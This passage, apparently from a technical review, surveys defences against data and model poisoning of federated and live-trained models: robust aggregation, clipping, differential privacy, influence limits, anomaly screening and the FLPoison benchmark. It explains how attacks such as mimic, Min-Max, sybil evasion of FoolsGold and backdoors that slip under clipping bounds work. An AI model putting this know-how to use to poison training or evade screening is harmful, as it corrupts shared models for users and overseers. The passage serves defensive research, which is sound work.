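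Robust rules can still be useful despite these results. On a smaller set of 6,000 images, Fang and colleagues also attacked the plain average, using the attack they had designed for the trimmed mean. When the attacker had partial knowledge, the average's error rose from 10% to 54%, while the median's rose from 13% to 19%. The median is clearly the better choice against attackers who can send any vector.

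Keeping the rule secret helps somewhat. The attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, and the attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%. But the Min-Max attack doesn't require knowledge of the rule. Every hostile client sends the honest average plus a harmful vector, made as large as possible while keeping the update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the running example, where honest updates are nearly at right angles, each account can send an update of ordinary length L in a direction the attacker chooses. Under a plain average, 100 such accounts shift the result by 0.001L, about a twentieth of the honest average. The shift is small in one round, but it is in the same direction every round.

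The tailored attacks are less worrying for a live-trained model for two reasons. They became effective only when more than 10% to 15% of clients were hostile, at least 100 times the share in the running example. They also require the attacker to choose the vectors it sends, which users can't do. Flipped labels resemble hostile ratings more closely, and they barely raised the error in the table. They did more harm on medical images of tissue, where they raised the trimmed mean's error from 17% to 37% but left the median's at 17%.

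In some simple models, however, poisoned data can do as much harm as gradient vectors the attacker chooses directly. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in these models, any gradient attack that settles down over time has an equally harmful data poisoning attack. The result covers systems that keep a personal model for each user alongside a shared one and whose training objective is convex, meaning it has no misleading local optima. In the paper's MNIST test, 2,000 crafted examples from one user were enough to take over a shared model trained with 60,000 honest ones.

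The attacker in that result chooses both the questions and the answers and can supply unlimited data. The users of a deployed model who come closest to that position are those whose written corrections become training text.

### When honest participants disagree

The most serious limit on robust rules is that the server can't distinguish an attacker's update from that of an honest client with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved an impossibility result based on this limit in their paper on bucketing.

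Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the honest average. Any training algorithm has cases where the squared gradient of the honest objective, which would be zero at the optimum, stays at δζ² or more, up to a constant factor. Longer training and more data per client don't lower this bound.

An attacker can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every hostile client copies the update of one honest client, so the rule gives that client's data too much weight. Screening individual updates cannot catch this, because each copy is identical to an honest update.

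The table shows accuracy on MNIST. The tests without attackers used 20 clients and made some digits much rarer than others. The mimic tests used 25 clients, five of them hostile, and all digits were equally common.

| Rule | Similar data, no attacker | Different data, no attacker | Different data, mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
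| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

When clients held different data, the plain average beat all three robust rules, with or without an attacker.

Bucketing, in the last column, is a partial fix. The server averages the updates within random groups, then applies the robust rule to the group averages. As with grouping users, the inputs become more alike, but a larger share of them may be contaminated. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that the benefit holds only on average over the random groupings. In an unlucky round, the group averages can differ as much as the original updates, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

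Bucketing preserves common complaints in user feedback but not rare ones. If 5% of users report the dosage problem, a random group of 100 contains about five of them, so the median of the group averages passes on most of the correction. If only 250 of 100,000 users report it, about 78% of the groups contain no reports, and the median is zero again. With larger groups, the median would reflect rarer complaints, but also smaller feedback campaigns.

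Whether disagreement can be overcome depends on its cause. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can go to zero if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once and the attacker fraction is small enough. As such a model improves, honest updates all shrink toward zero, so a hostile update stands out. This may describe users who ask about different subjects, since one large model can learn both rare medicines and Welsh grammar. The result doesn't apply when users want different answers to the same question, because no single answer satisfies them all.

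Farhadkhani and colleagues study this second kind of disagreement, with content moderation as one of their examples. They ask for a guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the honest users' average will be at most C times the largest disagreement between any two honest users. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if half the users are hostile, and that if F of the N users are hostile, C can never be smaller than F/(N − F).

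Suppose 100 users rate how strict a filter should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Eighty say 0 and 20 say 10, and the provider thinks 20 accounts may be hostile. If the 20 who said 10 are hostile, the honest users are unanimous and the guarantee requires an answer of exactly 0. But if 20 of those who said 0 are hostile, the honest average is 2.5. An algorithm that returns 0 is then wrong by a quarter of the full range, which equals the ratio of hostile to honest accounts (20/80).

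A provider that discards the 20 as outliers may therefore be discarding a minority's real opinion, and Farhadkhani and colleagues call this unethical. An attacker can also use this objection by claiming that its ratings are sincere. To tell sincere ratings from an attack, the provider needs evidence from outside the updates, such as who owns the accounts or whether the reported problem exists.

If attackers can only corrupt labels, the plain average may be the best rule available. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, assume that poisoned clients compute their updates correctly from wrongly labeled data. They prove that the plain average's squared error is proportional to δ²A², where δ is the fraction of clients that are poisoned and A is the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the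 honest average. When A is no larger than the differences among honest clients, no algorithm that must treat clients alike can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

In their experiments, one of ten clients changed each label b to 9 − b. When each client held only one kind of image, the plain average was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and the trimmed mean failed on neural networks. When the clients had similar data, the plain average was noticeably worse than the robust rules on the simplest model and about as good on neural networks.

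Of these settings, this is the closest to live training, where users choose their responses and the provider computes the gradients. But the result holds only while A stays small, and an account that submits 20 times the usual number of interactions can make A too large unless the provider limits how much each account counts.

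## Limiting how far any one user can move the model

Clipping is simpler than the median or Krum. The server keeps every update, shortens the long ones, and takes a plain average. In norm clipping, which many papers call norm bounding, the server chooses a threshold τ and replaces each update x with

x · min(1, τ/‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of x. Updates shorter than τ pass through unchanged. Longer ones keep their direction and shrink to length τ.

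If an attacker controls δn of the n updates, each of them has length at most τ after clipping, so together they add a vector no longer than δnτ to the sum. The server divides by n, so the attacker's contribution to the average has length at most

δτ

whatever the attacker sends and however much it knows. In the earlier example, one client in five sent −54 to drag the average to −10. A threshold of 1.2 turns −54 into −1.2, and the average becomes 0.56. This is well short of the honest 1.0, but the model still moves in the right direction.

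In the running example, the bound is 0.001τ. If the provider sets τ to the typical length L, 100 hostile accounts can contribute at most 0.001L, which is a twentieth of the honest average's length (0.02L). Without clipping, those accounts could stop the model from learning by sending updates about 20 times the typical length. Clipping raises the number of accounts needed to about 2,000.

Clipping does better here than the 0.045L worst case for robust rules in general because it also assumes that honest updates are no longer than τ. Similarly, Karimireddy and colleagues note that if every honest update is shorter than ρ, clipping at ρ keeps the squared error to about δ²ρ², well below the δρ² that their definition of robustness allows.

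Clipping also preserves rare complaints better than the median does. In the earlier case of 250 users who report wrong dosages, the clipped average includes their correction at full strength if their updates have ordinary length, while the median discards it.

But a threshold that is too low changes what the model learns even when nobody attacks. In the toy version of Tab, clipping at 0.10 would make an acceptance (+0.30) count no more than a rejection (−0.10). With one suggestion per user, the break-even acceptance rate would rise from 25% to 50%, as it did under the median. Clipping at 0.20 would raise it to 33%.

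### How tight the threshold has to be

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping thresholds on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. In each round, the server drew 30 clients, including one attacker who tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker trained a harmful change and multiplied it by 30 so that it would survive averaging. With a threshold of 3, the change could be no longer than 0.1 before multiplication. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, but worked much better with a little random noise added to the clipped updates.

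These margins are narrow, and the right threshold depends on the model and the data. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, ran similar attacks, in which one hostile client took part in every round and tried to change the model's answers on common inputs:

| Task | Slowed honest learning | Stopped the attack | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.0 | 5.0 | 30 |

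A fixed threshold also gets looser over time, because honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recompute the threshold every round as 1.5 times the median length of the updates. An attacker can't move the median far without controlling nearly half the clients. This rule stopped the attacks without slowing training, with thresholds between 0.24 and 0.86 for the digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for the photographs. The researchers also designed cryptographic proofs that let a server check the length of an update that secure aggregation hides, but the provider of a live-trained model can measure the length directly.

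A provider that trains on its users' interactions should clip the sum of each account's gradients, because if it clipped each interaction separately, an attacker could compensate by sending more of them. Suppose an honest user and a script each produce 20 times the usual number of interactions. If the honest user's interactions are mostly unrelated, their gradients partly cancel, and their sum is only about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as long as a typical account's. The script's gradients all point the same way, so their sum is at least 20 times the typical length. Clipping both sums to 1.5 times the typical length removes more than 90% of the script's influence, but also two-thirds of the honest user's.

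Clipping also removes much of the advantage of sending crafted updates. Lycklama and colleagues found that, with a suitable threshold, attackers who only corrupted their data were at least 60% as successful as those who controlled their updates directly. Users of a deployed model can only supply data, so clipping helps the provider less than it helps a federated server. Its main use in live training is to stop attackers from gaining influence by submitting a lot of data.

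### Centered clipping

Norm clipping limits each update's distance from zero, and this limit is looser than it needs to be when honest updates are similar. Suppose honest clients send numbers between 9 and 11, averaging 10, and a tenth of the clients are hostile. To leave honest updates unchanged, the server needs a threshold of 11, so the attackers can each send −11 and pull the average down to 7.9. If the server already had a reference point near 10, it could clip each update's distance from that point to 1, and the attackers could pull the average down only to about 9.9.

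Karimireddy and colleagues call this centered clipping. Each round works as follows:

1. Start with v, the result of the previous round.
2. For each update xᵢ, compute the difference xᵢ − v and clip it to length τ.
3. Add the average of the clipped differences to v.
4. Optionally repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new v. One pass was usually enough.

They proved that if at most 10% of the clients are hostile, the expected squared error after *l* passes is at most

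(9.7δ)ˡ · 3E₀ + 4000 · δ · ρ²

where E₀ is the expected squared error of the starting point. The first term reflects a bad starting point and fades with each pass. At δ = 0.001, each pass divides it by about 100, but at δ = 0.1 each pass removes only 3%. The second term never fades. In the running example it is 8L², which allows an error of 2.8L, or 140 times the length of the honest average. A server that ignored its users and always returned zero would be off by only 0.02L.

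The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, 5 of them hostile in most tests, and centered clipping performed best in almost every case. Accuracy also stayed good for values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000, a much wider range than in the backdoor experiments. The attacks in these tests aimed to reduce overall accuracy.

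Centering would hardly matter in the running example. Users' updates are almost at right angles to the honest average, so the distance from a typical update to that average differs from the update's own length by about 0.02%. The reference point could also become a weakness, since an attacker might gradually shift it over many rounds.

### Evidence with realistic numbers of attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested how much protection a real system needs, using the small attacker fractions they consider realistic. They argue that controlling 25% of the clients is implausible. Besides paying for phones, the attacker would have to stay hidden from antimalware software and Android's own checks, and would need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing ad fraud. An insider at the app's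 developer might control that many clients, but could probably control the server as well.

The table shows accuracy under the plain average, with no defense. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records in tabular form.

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
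| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the plain average is highly robust in practice. This seems right for data poisoning, but losing nine or ten points to one hostile client in 10,000 is a serious failure. The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain, because the paper later gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

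With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these realistic levels cost more than one point. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. Since the simplest defense did as well as the others, it makes sense to choose the one that does the least harm when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients holding different data. These figures appear to be for training without an attack:

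| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Norm clipping also takes about as much computation as the plain average. Its one weak result came from a longer test, in which 0.1% of clients sent crafted updates for 5,000 rounds. Norm clipping lost a little under five points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. At one round every five hours, an attack that long would take almost three years.

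Part of this robustness comes from random sampling. The server picked 25 to 50 clients per round, so with 0.1% of clients compromised, at least 95% of rounds contained no attacker. The model could recover between attacks. Live training lacks this protection unless the provider samples its users.

The finding from Shejwalkar and colleagues that carries over best to live training is that a reasonable limit on each client's data makes data poisoning ineffective. The more wrongly labeled examples a client trains on, the longer its update becomes. Their strongest data poisoning attacks on the two image sets gave each hostile client 20,000 or 50,000 examples, about 1,000 times what an honest client held. They suggest that an attacker could use at most 100 times the average in practice. A limit is easier to enforce in live training, because the provider counts each user's data itself. If it capped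 each account's weight at three times the average user's, the 100 hostile accounts could have at most 0.3% of the total weight, however many conversations they scripted.

All of these tests used untargeted attacks on small image and tabular models, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. They measured average accuracy, which would barely change if an attacker altered a language model's answers on one subject.

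### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the outcome of a computation depends very little on any one person's data. Researchers developed it to protect privacy, but if a model reveals little about what a user contributed, that user can't have changed it much either. At the level of users, the definition is as follows. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in what one user contributed, and let O be any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that recommend a certain product. Training is private if, for every such D, D′ and O,

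Pr[training on D gives an outcome in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives an outcome in O] + γ

ε measures the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values being stronger, and γ, which most papers write as δ, is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so an outcome that would have had a 20% chance without a hostile user's data has at most a 22.1% chance with it, plus γ.

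To get this guarantee, the server clips each update and then adds random noise, as Aramoon, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Meta Federated Learning*. One user can move the sum of the clipped updates by at most τ, so noise of about that size or larger hides what the user did. But 100 users working together can move the sum by up to 100τ, while the noise stays the same size.

The guarantee weakens exponentially as more users collude. Each user whose data is replaced can multiply an outcome's probability by up to e^ε, so *k* colluding users can multiply it by up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 100 colluders, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The limit then does not constrain any outcome that already had more than a 1 in 22,000 chance. The allowance γ grows by a factor of about 210,000.

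This general calculation is pessimistic. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a measure designed for Gaussian noise, in which a single number μ describes the guarantee and K colluders raise it only to Kμ. If μ is 0.03, the guarantee for one user is roughly ε = 0.1 with γ at three or four in a million. Under the general formula, 100 colluders could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to about 75%. The Gaussian measure limits that probability to 4%, but the colluders could still raise a 1% chance to 75%.

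Noise is also a problem for large models because the server adds it to every parameter. Suppose the noise on each parameter of the sum has a standard deviation τ equal to L. With 100,000 users and the roughly one trillion parameters of Composer 2, the noise in the average has a length of about 10L, or 500 times the honest average. Random noise does less harm than a deliberate push of the same length, but 10L is still a lot of noise. If the provider trained only a million added parameters, the noise would have a length of about 0.01L, half that of the honest average.

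Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) used this second approach with a language model in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*. They trained a small set of parameters added to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each prompt, they combined the gradients from all the sampled responses and clipped the total once, so generating more responses doesn't weaken the guarantee. With ε = 8, the model kept 85% of the gain from non-private training on MATH and 90% on GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on a test of common-sense questions. On MATH, the extra noise needed for a guarantee with ε = 1 lowered the score by at most 1.2 points.

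These results show that models can learn from rewards despite clipping and noise, but the privacy guarantee only weakly limits a user's influence. At ε = 8, it allows a single prompt to multiply the probability of an outcome by as much as e^8, or about 3,000. The guarantee is per prompt, so the factor for a user who contributes two is about 9 million. Clipping would give a provider most of its protection against hostile users.

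Guarantees for whole users require limits on everything a user contributes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a standard method, which keeps at most *b* examples per user, much like the data cap above. Dropping the rest biases the data against heavy users. The alternative is to clip each user's combined contribution. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does both with a collection of emails. It averages the loss over a limited sample of each person's emails, then clips the resulting gradient. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026) tests clipping in a simulated system that chooses options for users and learns from their responses. With ten interactions per user, clipping each user's total kept 96.4% of the non-private performance, compared with 90.6% for protecting each interaction separately and converting the guarantee to whole users.

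The same problem arises with ratings. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examines a classic method that flips each label with some probability. To protect a user who gives *m* labels, the method must keep each true label with probability e^(ε/m)/(1 + e^(ε/m)). With ε = 1, this is 73% for a user with one label but 50.2% for a user with 100, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The error grows as users contribute more labels, even though more data should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues instead average each user's gradient, remove outliers and add noise. In their tests on sentiment and summarization, this beat other methods with user-level guarantees.

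The method protects the reward model, where an attacker could otherwise influence the updates of honest users. The guarantee also covers any model trained with the private reward model, as long as the ratings don't affect that model in any other way.

### Influence that users have to earn

All of these limits treat a new account the same as a reliable long-term user. Recommender systems faced this problem earlier, when sellers used fake accounts to promote their products. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami's 2008 summary of their work, describes an algorithm called the influence limiter, which lets raters earn influence by being useful.

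Suppose the system is predicting how much Ann will like various films. Whenever another user rates a film, the system records how far that rating moved its prediction for Ann. Once Ann rates the film herself, the system can tell whether the other user's rating made the prediction better or worse. The limiter then scales down that user's next rating so that it can increase the error by at most the total amount the user's past ratings have reduced it, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. For example, a user who has reduced the error by 0.5 in total, with an allowance of 0.01, can increase it by at most 0.51 with the next rating.

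No account can ever do more than *c/n* of net damage, so an attacker with *n* accounts can do at most *c*, whatever the proportion of honest users. Raters also maximize their influence by rating honestly.

This protection also makes the system ignore some of what honest newcomers tell it. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that in the worst case any system with the same protection must lose about that much. Until the system has seen many ratings, it can't distinguish an expert from someone guessing at random. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles the loss. But if the attacker can create unlimited accounts, the system has to ignore everyone.

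This idea is hard to transfer to a language model because nobody like Ann later rates the same response. A provider could check whether an account's updates help the model predict other users' feedback, but this would be expensive and would count against people with unusual needs. Users who give only a few ratings would have little influence for as long as they used the product. The accounting also treats all errors as interchangeable, so an account could earn credit with 1,000 helpful ratings on Python code and use it to make one harmful change to medical advice.

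*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes. But the guarantee covers users who decide whether to deal with one another and can avoid people they distrust, whereas the users of a shared model all get the same parameters.

### Why a short update can still do harm

Clipping limits the size of a change to the parameters, but users are affected by how the model's answers change. A small change can greatly alter the answers on one subject if it is made to parameters that matter mostly for that subject.

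Suppose the honest average, which has length 0.02L, is spread evenly over 10,000 unrelated subjects, each with its own direction in parameter space. Its component in any one subject's direction has length 0.02L/√10,000, or 0.0002L. If the 100 hostile accounts all push on one subject, they can move the model by 0.001L in that direction, five times as far as all the honest users together. They can do this even when clipping works as designed and limits their combined contribution to a twentieth of the honest average's length.

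Lycklama and colleagues saw a similar effect with backdoors that fit inside the clipping bound. With one hostile client in every round, attacks on common inputs stayed below 10% success throughout training. Attacks on rare inputs, which honest clients seldom corrected, reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on the photographs. The hostile client made up about 3% of each round, a far larger share than in the running example. The paper considers it unlikely that an attacker could take part so consistently in federated learning, because that would require controlling more than 1% of a huge pool of phones, but live training doesn't have this barrier.

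## Screening contributions for anomalies

Clipping limits the size of each account's update but not its direction. Screening methods try to identify hostile updates and give them less weight or none. To do this, they must compare each update with a reference, and the choice of reference largely determines which attackers they catch and which honest users they penalize.

### Comparison with trusted data

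Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small dataset that outsiders can't poison. Google, for example, had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create one. In each round, the server:

1. trains the current model on the trusted data, which gives a trusted update x₀;
2. gives each client's update xᵢ a trust score, tᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, x₀)), where the cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions;
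3. rescales every update to the length of x₀;
4. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

x̂ = (1/Σtⱼ) · Σ tᵢ · (‖x₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) · xᵢ

FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the trusted one, and a very long update has no extra influence. With 100 trusted examples and 20% of clients hostile, FLTrust's error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs was 20% under the strongest attack, compared with 75% for the median under the attack designed for it. Without an attack, FLTrust's error was 18% and the plain average's was 16%. The client data still greatly reduced the error. On handwritten digits, a model trained on the trusted examples alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

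FLTrust would work badly on single users' updates in the running example, where an honest update has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the honest average. Even if x₀ pointed exactly along that average, honest users would have trust scores of about 0.02. If each of the 100 hostile accounts sent a vector at 45 degrees to x₀, halfway towards some harmful direction, its score would be 0.71, or 35 times an honest user's. The 100 accounts would then push the model in the harmful direction about 25% harder than the 99,900 honest users push it in the right direction. Under clipping, the hostile accounts' push was only a twentieth as strong as the honest users'.

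Because users can't choose their vectors, an account would need at least 2,500 users' worth of ordinary interactions to average out enough noise for a score that high, so a cap on data per account removes most of this weakness. FLTrust also discards useful information. If the trusted data contains nothing about an uncommon medicine, a correction that concerns only that medicine is at right angles to x₀ and gets no weight.

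*Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) tests what each client's model does instead of measuring the direction of its update. The server runs every client's model on data it holds and records the errors on each example, which can distinguish two models with the same accuracy. It also compares the smallest changes to an input that would flip each model's answer. Clients with large errors or unusual decision boundaries get less weight. Because honest clients sometimes deviate too, the method scores each client on a moving average. Running a separate copy of a language model for each of 100,000 users would take far too much computation, but a provider could test large groups of accounts this way.

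### Comparison with other clients

FoolsGold looks for clients that are too similar to one another. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reasoned that honest clients hold different data, while sybil accounts share one goal and so send similar updates. Their method needs no trusted data and no estimate of the number of attackers. For clients *i* and *j*, it adds up each one's past updates and compares the totals:

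sᵢⱼ = cos(Σ xᵢ, Σ xⱼ)

Each client's weight then depends on its closest match:

αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

An honest client might resemble a sybil by chance, so FoolsGold first multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ whenever vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, where v is a client's highest similarity to any other client. It then divides all the weights by the largest one and replaces each weight α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. The logarithm pushes weights toward 0 or 1, so a client whose closest match is below about 0.38 keeps its full weight, and one whose closest match is above about 0.62 loses all of it.

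For example, suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to an honest client. The honest client's similarity shrinks from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.04, so the client keeps its full weight. The sybils' weights start at 0.05 and end at zero.

In one test, FoolsGold stopped 990 sybils from making a digit model read 1s as 7s, with only 10 honest clients taking part. No rule that relies on an honest majority could do this. FoolsGold was weakest against a single attacker, whose update has no accomplice's update to resemble, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. They also describe how sybils can evade it. One adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, which makes the two updates look different without changing their sum.

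The running example suits FoolsGold better than FLTrust, because honest updates are nearly at right angles and similar ones stand out. Its memory also helps. Suppose hostile accounts behave normally except for a shared push that makes up a tenth of each update's length. Two of them have a similarity of only 0.01 in one round. Over many rounds the shared part adds up while the unrelated parts partly cancel, so the similarity passes 0.38 after about 60 rounds and 0.62 after about 160, or roughly five weeks. (The main experiments in the paper compared single rounds, without this history.)

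The computation and storage required are a serious obstacle. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server also has to store their updates. With 100,000 users, there are about 5 billion pairs to compare, the same as for Krum. Comparing only part of the model reduces storage, and FoolsGold uses just the output layer of a neural network.

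### Clusters and shared directions

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) note in *FLAME* that an attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update, so it can make a backdoored model arbitrarily hard to detect. FLAME therefore combines screening with other defenses. It filters out only the models that deviate most in direction, clips the remaining ones to the median length, and then adds random noise in proportion to that length to remove whatever is left of the backdoor. Filtering and clipping first reduces the amount of noise needed.

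FLAME filters the clients' models by grouping them according to the angles between them, using a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. If the method always made two groups, an attacker who planted two different backdoors could probably get at least one of them grouped with honest models.

In live training, honest updates may not form a cluster for FLAME to keep. When updates are nearly at right angles to each other, each one is about equally far from all the others, and the only tightly packed group could be the attackers' updates. FLAME would need each update to come from a large group of users, so that the honest updates resembled each other.

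Spectral filtering looks for a direction in which the updates vary unusually much. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed one version, DnC (divide-and-conquer), in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). The server picks a random subset of the parameters to save computation, subtracts the mean from every update, and finds the direction along which the results vary most. It then measures how far each update lies along that direction and drops the most extreme ones.

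Suppose honest updates in the running example vary equally in a million directions, so each direction accounts for a millionth of the total variation. If the 100 hostile accounts all push one way, their direction accounts for about a thousandth, and they stand out. Real users don't vary so evenly. If 1% of the variation comes from whether people write Python, that direction has ten times as much variation as the attackers' direction, and the filter drops people who write a lot of Python.

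### Comparison with a client's own past

FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts what each client should send next. Suppose a client's data favors a parameter value of 3, and its update is the remaining distance. When the model is at 1, the client sends 2. If the model moves to 1.5, the client should now send 1.5, and a sudden −4 would look suspicious. For a large model, the server predicts

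(predicted update) = (client's last update) + H · (latest change in the model)

where H is an estimate of how updates change as the model moves. The server averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into two groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) uses the same kind of check and also addresses recovery, since removing the attackers doesn't repair a model they have already damaged. Ideally the server would retrain from scratch without them, but a new attack could force it to retrain again.

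A consistency check works best against attackers who craft each update in response to what others send. It is less effective against clients who train faithfully on wrong data, because their updates are as predictable as an honest client's. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector, one such check, often failed to identify malicious clients when clients held different kinds of data.

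Screening clients by how well their contributions match predictions would probably fail more often in live training, because the predictions rely on each client keeping roughly the same data, whereas a user brings new data every round. Someone who fixes a web page in the morning and writes a database query in the afternoon would look inconsistent, while a script that rejects every suggestion would look quite consistent.

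### The FLPoison benchmark

Most defenses look good in the paper that introduces them. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLPoison, a benchmark that compares defenses under the same conditions. It tests 17 defenses against 15 attacks on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clients take either one training step per round or several passes over their data, and they hold either similar or different mixtures of images. This gives 2,040 settings in total.

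Eight of the attacks are model poisoning attacks meant to ruin accuracy. The other seven use poisoned data to plant particular errors, mostly backdoors, and some also manipulate the update. The table gives averages over the attacks and training conditions. Attack success is the share of poisoned test images that the model labels as the attacker wanted, so lower is better.

| Defense | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
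|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Spectral filtering (DnC) | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | failed to run | 47.9% | failed to run |

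FLTrust preserved accuracy best, followed by spectral filtering. FLAME was the most consistent against planted errors. Multi-Krum did worse than no defense against model poisoning on MNIST but had the lowest attack success of any defense on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold's failures came from settings that didn't adapt to the data, so its results are little evidence for or against the idea behind it.

Differences between clients hurt almost every defense. With one training step per round on MNIST, giving clients different mixtures of digits lowered average accuracy under model poisoning from 94.4% to 55.0% for FLAME, from 95.1% to 66.1% for spectral filtering, and from 91.9% to 52.3% for the median. FLTrust's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%, because it doesn't need honest clients' updates to be similar. However, the server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, an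 advantage that a provider training on new kinds of requests wouldn't have.

Norm clipping did little against data poisoning in this benchmark, which seems to contradict the case for it in the previous section. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attackers, they tested shares from 10% to 48%. The limit that clipping puts on the attackers' combined influence is 100 times as high at 10% as at 0.1%. The benchmark is therefore useful for ranking defenses under heavy attack, but much less informative about an attack by 100 accounts in 100,000. Its running times are relevant at any share. Spectral filtering took 735 times as long as a plain average and FoolsGold 1,634 times, while FLTrust was fairly fast.

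### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

All of these methods need to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) cites work showing that someone who has only a client's gradients can reconstruct the data behind them, so a server that can screen updates could also use them to spy on clients. Fung and colleagues assume that the system doesn't use secure aggregation.

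Cryptography can reduce the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that filters updates using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. The proofs of update length in the previous section require less computation, but they support only clipping.

A provider that already holds its users' conversations doesn't face this conflict, unless it has promised not to read them.

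### Screening the training examples

A provider with access to the logs can also screen conversations before it computes any gradient. This screening protects a reward model as well as the main model.

**Classifiers and model judges** filter text by its content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of blocked terms and then a classifier to remove text on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the material, and their other abilities didn't suffer.

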